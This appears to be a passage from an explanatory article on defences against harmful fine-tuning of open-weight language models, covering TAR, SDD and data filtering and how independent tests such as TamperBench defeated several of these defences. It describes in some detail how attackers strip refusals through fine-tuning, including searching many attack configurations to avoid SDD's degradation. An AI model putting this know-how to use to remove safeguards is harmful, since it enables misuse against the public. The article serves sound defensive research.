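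head start = best score from the released model − best score from a randomly initialised model

where the attacker trains both models on the same few examples and can try many configurations. Suppose 100 examples bring the released model to 85 percent on the harmful task and the random one to 60 percent. The head start is then 25 points. At zero or below, the attacker might as well start from scratch. For a large language model that would be an enormous obstacle, since pretraining costs far more than fine-tuning.

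The training method simulates the attacker. In each round, the program fine-tunes the model on the harmful task for a few steps, then changes the starting weights so that this simulated attack would have ended with a higher error on that task. It also trains the model on the desired task, because otherwise the easiest solution would be to unlearn everything.

In a small experiment, Henderson and colleagues trained a tiny version of BERT, a model that classifies text, to identify people's professions from short biographies while blocking it from learning to identify their gender. They had replaced the pronouns to make gender harder to identify. An attacker who tried 50 configurations did about as well with the blocked model as with a random one. Simulating only 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough to resist attacks of up to 1,000 steps. An older method, which removes information from a model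 without simulating fine-tuning, gave no protection.

Blocking a single known task is much easier than blocking harmful requests in general, because answering harmful requests takes the same knowledge and writing skills as answering harmless ones. Henderson and colleagues left larger models and broader tasks to later work, and warned against too much confidence in their mechanism.

### TAR: training against simulated attacks

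Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied the same idea to a chat model with 8 billion weights, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their method, TAR (tampering attack resistance), works as follows:

1. Give the model an ordinary safeguard, either by suppressing its knowledge of a dangerous subject or by training it to refuse. This safeguard doesn't need to resist fine-tuning yet.
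2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on harmful data for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
3. Measure how far the attack succeeded, using a loss that is low if the safeguard survived.
4. Calculate which changes to the attacked copy's weights would lower that loss, and apply them to the original model.
5. In the same update, train the original on ordinary text and penalise changes in how it represents that text internally, to preserve its other abilities.
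6. Repeat with new simulated attacks, 750 times in the version that suppresses knowledge.

The quantity that training tries to minimise is

total loss = λ × (loss after a simulated attack) + (loss on ordinary text)

where λ sets how much resistance matters relative to general ability. The team used 3 or 4 for dangerous knowledge and 0.1 for refusals.

Step 4 uses an approximation, because calculating exactly how each starting weight affects the result of 64 training steps would take too much computation. The program treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, so it makes the same changes to the original that would help the attacked copy.

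The choice of loss in step 3 mattered a great deal. Henderson and colleagues had maximised the attacker's error. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the error rose sharply for the first few steps of the attack and then fell quickly, so the defence only delayed the attacker. They got better results by making the attacked model's predictions about dangerous text as uncertain as possible, which eventually worked throughout the simulated attack.

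They then tested the knowledge version with 24 to 26 fine-tuning attacks for each subject, many unlike those used in training. The table gives percent accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25. The last column covers MMLU questions on unrelated subjects.

| Subject | Original model | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks | Best other defence, after attacks | Unrelated subjects, original → TAR |
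|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 61.3 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 44.3 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Computer security | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 41.3 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

By these figures, TAR resisted fine-tuning far better than the other defences, but it lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 points before any attack. In the biology version, the model lost about 30 percent of its score above chance on those subjects. This would affect ordinary users, such as someone studying history, as well as attackers.

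The version that protects refusals did less well. After five kinds of fine-tuning attack, jailbreaks succeeded against it 63.9 percent of the time on average, compared with 72.5 percent for the undefended model. Before the attacks, it scored 6.3 out of 10 on the conversation test MT-Bench, while the undefended model scored 8.1. Tamirisa and colleagues also found that TAR was less resistant to some attacks that differed from those in its training.

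### SDD: making the attack damage the model

Harmful fine-tuning makes a model's harmful answers more likely and its previous answers to the same requests less likely. Normally those previous answers are refusals, so pushing them down does little damage. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SDD*, short for self-degraded defence, replaced the refusals with something the attacker would want to keep:

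1. They collected harmful requests in 14 categories, for a training set of 8,000 pairs.
2. They paired each request with a good answer to an unrelated, harmless question. A request for help with bullying might get a short biography of a novelist.
3. A program compared the meaning of each request and its answer, and replaced any answer that came too close to the subject.
4. They fine-tuned the model on these pairs in the usual way.

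The defended model answers harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text. An attacker who trains it to comply has to make such text less likely. The model writes the same kind of text for ordinary users, so the attack should damage its general ability.

Chen and colleagues support this with a theorem about a greatly simplified model. They prove that harmful fine-tuning can lower general ability under some conditions, but not that it will. The attack makes good answers less likely only when they follow a harmful request, and a model could in principle learn to stop giving them there and keep giving them everywhere else. Tests are therefore needed to find out whether the damage spreads to other requests.

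It did spread in the team's own tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The scores are percentages on MMLU and on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions.

| Version | MMLU | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.4 | 33.4 |
| With SDD | 47.0 | 33.0 |
| With SDD, after harmless fine-tuning | 49.1 | 35.0 |
| With SDD, after harmful fine-tuning | 29.3 | 13.8 |

Unlike TAR, SDD barely reduced the model's performance on these tests for ordinary users, even if they fine-tuned it for harmless purposes. Harmful fine-tuning removed about 80 percent of the SDD model's above-chance MMLU score. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the SDD model gave no answers that got the highest harmfulness rating, compared with 80 percent for the undefended model.

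The ability table omits the undefended model after the same harmful fine-tuning, so some of the drop in scores could come from harsh training rather than from SDD. But Yang and colleagues had found no drop in the same model's MMLU score after training on 100 harmful examples, so SDD probably explains most of the drop. OpenBookQA questions have four options, so a model that had only lost its knowledge should score about 25 percent. The actual score of 13.8 percent suggests that something about the form or scoring of the answers changed too.

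SDD also makes the model behave strangely, answering harmful questions with unrelated essays and no explanation. The researchers made a variant in which the model first says that it refuses, and reported that this protected the model about as well as the original.

Other recent methods aim to make a model collapse under attack. *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) presents one called SEAM, which it claims is the first such mechanism for large language models to counter harmful fine-tuning effectively. It also describes two others from around the same time. CTRAP simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the model so that, after that step, it tends to produce a fixed token. Token Buncher is meant to counter attackers who use reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did in its attack on gpt-oss.

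### What happened in independent tests

TamperBench is the broadest independent test of these defences, although it doesn't include SEAM, CTRAP or Token Buncher. Hossain and colleagues first tested models released by the defences' developers, then applied seven defences themselves to Llama-3-8B, its chat version and Qwen3-8B. They attacked all of these models using the same search as for the undefended models, with the same limit on how much ability a model could lose.

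The released TAR model was already badly damaged before any attack, scoring about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. In 22 percent of its answers it wrote out one of the options without giving the letter, so the grading program couldn't recognise the answer. Hossain and colleagues attribute 8 points of the fall to answer format, though regrading with a language model raised the score by only 6 points, to 0.24. Even after regrading, the model's score above chance was about three-fifths lower than the undefended model's.

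In return, TAR gave some protection. The highest StrongREJECT score that any attack achieved was 0.12 lower than for the undefended model, and after malicious tampering the model still refused 38 percent of harmful requests, compared with 10 percent for the undefended model. But the attacker is left with a much weaker model. The limit on lost ability is relative to the defended model's own score, so an attack on it could count as successful even if the model's ability score was about 0.16, which would have been too low for an attack on the undefended model to count.

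SDD's protection mostly disappeared. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the average harmfulness of SDD-defended models after malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended model's. The same was true of Booster, CRL and RSN-Tune, three defences that work in other ways. The attacked models included in these averages all kept at least 90 percent of their pre-attack MMLU-Pro score, so they did not undergo the collapse that SDD is supposed to cause.

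Hossain and colleagues did reproduce part of the original result. When they repeated some of the SDD experiments, the defence resisted fine-tuning on 10 examples, and training on 50 or 100 reduced the model's MMLU-Pro score. But they had to use a learning rate 40 times as high as in the original paper to get much of a defensive effect. The most likely explanation for the difference between their findings and the original paper's is that they searched over many attack configurations. Some attacks damage an SDD model and others don't, as was also true of undefended models, so an attacker who tries many configurations can keep one that does no damage.

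Two other defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, did the most damage to the models they were meant to protect. CTRL rewrites training data to make it safer, and T-Vaccine disturbs the model's internal representations during safety training so that it learns to withstand such changes. On the two Llama models, both defences lowered MMLU-Pro scores from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, slightly worse than guessing. Yet the average StrongREJECT score after malicious attacks was at least 0.70.

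Neither method may be to blame for the damage. Fine-tuning on CTRL's data without its rewriting step did as much damage as the full method, and the resulting model tended to copy an answer from the examples in the prompt. T-Vaccine's developers had measured ability only after further fine-tuning on a particular task, so they may not have intended people to use the defended model without that step. Still, a developer could not release a model so damaged, however well it resisted attack.

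### Weaker attacks and better settings

Many of these defences were designed for a weaker attacker than the one in TamperBench. Booster, for example, trains a model so that it learns as little as possible from a single step of harmful fine-tuning. That might protect a fine-tuning service against a customer whose data contains a few harmful examples, but it is probably not enough to stop someone who has the weights and can train for as long as they like.

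Hossain and colleagues tried a weaker attack, limited to 64 steps and using mostly harmless data. They also tuned the settings of Booster and a simplified form of TAR, then searched for the best attack on each defended model. Booster lowered the StrongREJECT score on Qwen3-8B after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. On the base version of Llama-3-8B, it lowered the score only from 0.56 to 0.41. The simplified TAR lowered the chat version's score from 0.39 to 0.22.

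Tuning also made the defences less damaging in five of six cases. For instance, Booster lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score by 14 points before tuning and by 8 after. But 8 points is still nearly a fifth of that model's score, and more than the losses careful attackers have typically caused. The tuned defences did little against the full-strength attack, and every score was at least 0.82.

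These results make Booster promising for a company that controls how customers fine-tune its models, but developers of open-weight models have little reason to rely on it because nobody can limit an attacker to 64 steps.

### Why early claims did not hold up

A defence can do well in its developers' tests and fail in someone else's, even if the developers were honest. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined TAR and RepNoise, an earlier defence that tries to turn a model's internal representations of harmful material into noise. They mostly used the kinds of attack that the developers had claimed to resist, and found that small differences in how they ran the tests could determine whether a defence appeared to work.

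A developer has to stop every attack, while an attacker needs only one that works. The average success rate over a fixed list of attacks doesn't measure this, because it can be low even if a few attacks succeed completely. Ordinary variation between training runs can also make a defence look reliable when it isn't. Qi and colleagues also warn that tests can miss a defence's side effects, and that models that seem to have unlearned dangerous information often still contain it in a form that is easy to recover.

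Qi and colleagues recommend narrower claims about defences, like those made for safes. One common rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of ordinary tools for 15 minutes. Buyers know what protection they are getting and don't assume the safe is impossible to open. A claim that a model resists a stated range of fine-tuning attacks up to a stated budget would be similarly useful. They credit both teams with specifying which attacks they meant to stop, and accept that such defences may already make some attacks harder.

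Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers across the field often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best defences resisted several hundred in independent tests.

Newer tests are meant to close some of the gaps. *TamperTest* introduces a framework that measures safety and general ability throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after. This could show whether a defended model loses its refusals before its general ability, which matters for methods like SDD because an attacker can stop training at any point. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues more broadly that resisting fine-tuning is not enough when users can manipulate prompts or internal representations with less effort and without changing the weights.

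### Leaving the knowledge out

Filtering the pretraining data avoids much of this difficulty, because a model that never learned something can't reveal it when its refusals are gone. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, after removing 8 to 9 percent of the documents to exclude material related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such material, more than ten times what defences added after pretraining could withstand, and the team observed no loss of unrelated abilities. A stripped model of this kind does lack a lot of capability, but only in the filtered subject, and the developer caused that loss before release. The models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Filtering also doesn't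 prevent misuse that needs no special knowledge, such as writing harassment. The experiments covered only small models without chat training.

Even this result depends on how much an attacker is willing to spend. A forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that the 10,000 steps cost only about $200, roughly what it cost to remove the refusals of Llama 2-Chat in 2023. Larger models cost more to fine-tune at each step, but according to the post, nobody has rigorously studied how the number of steps needed to defeat a defence changes with model size.
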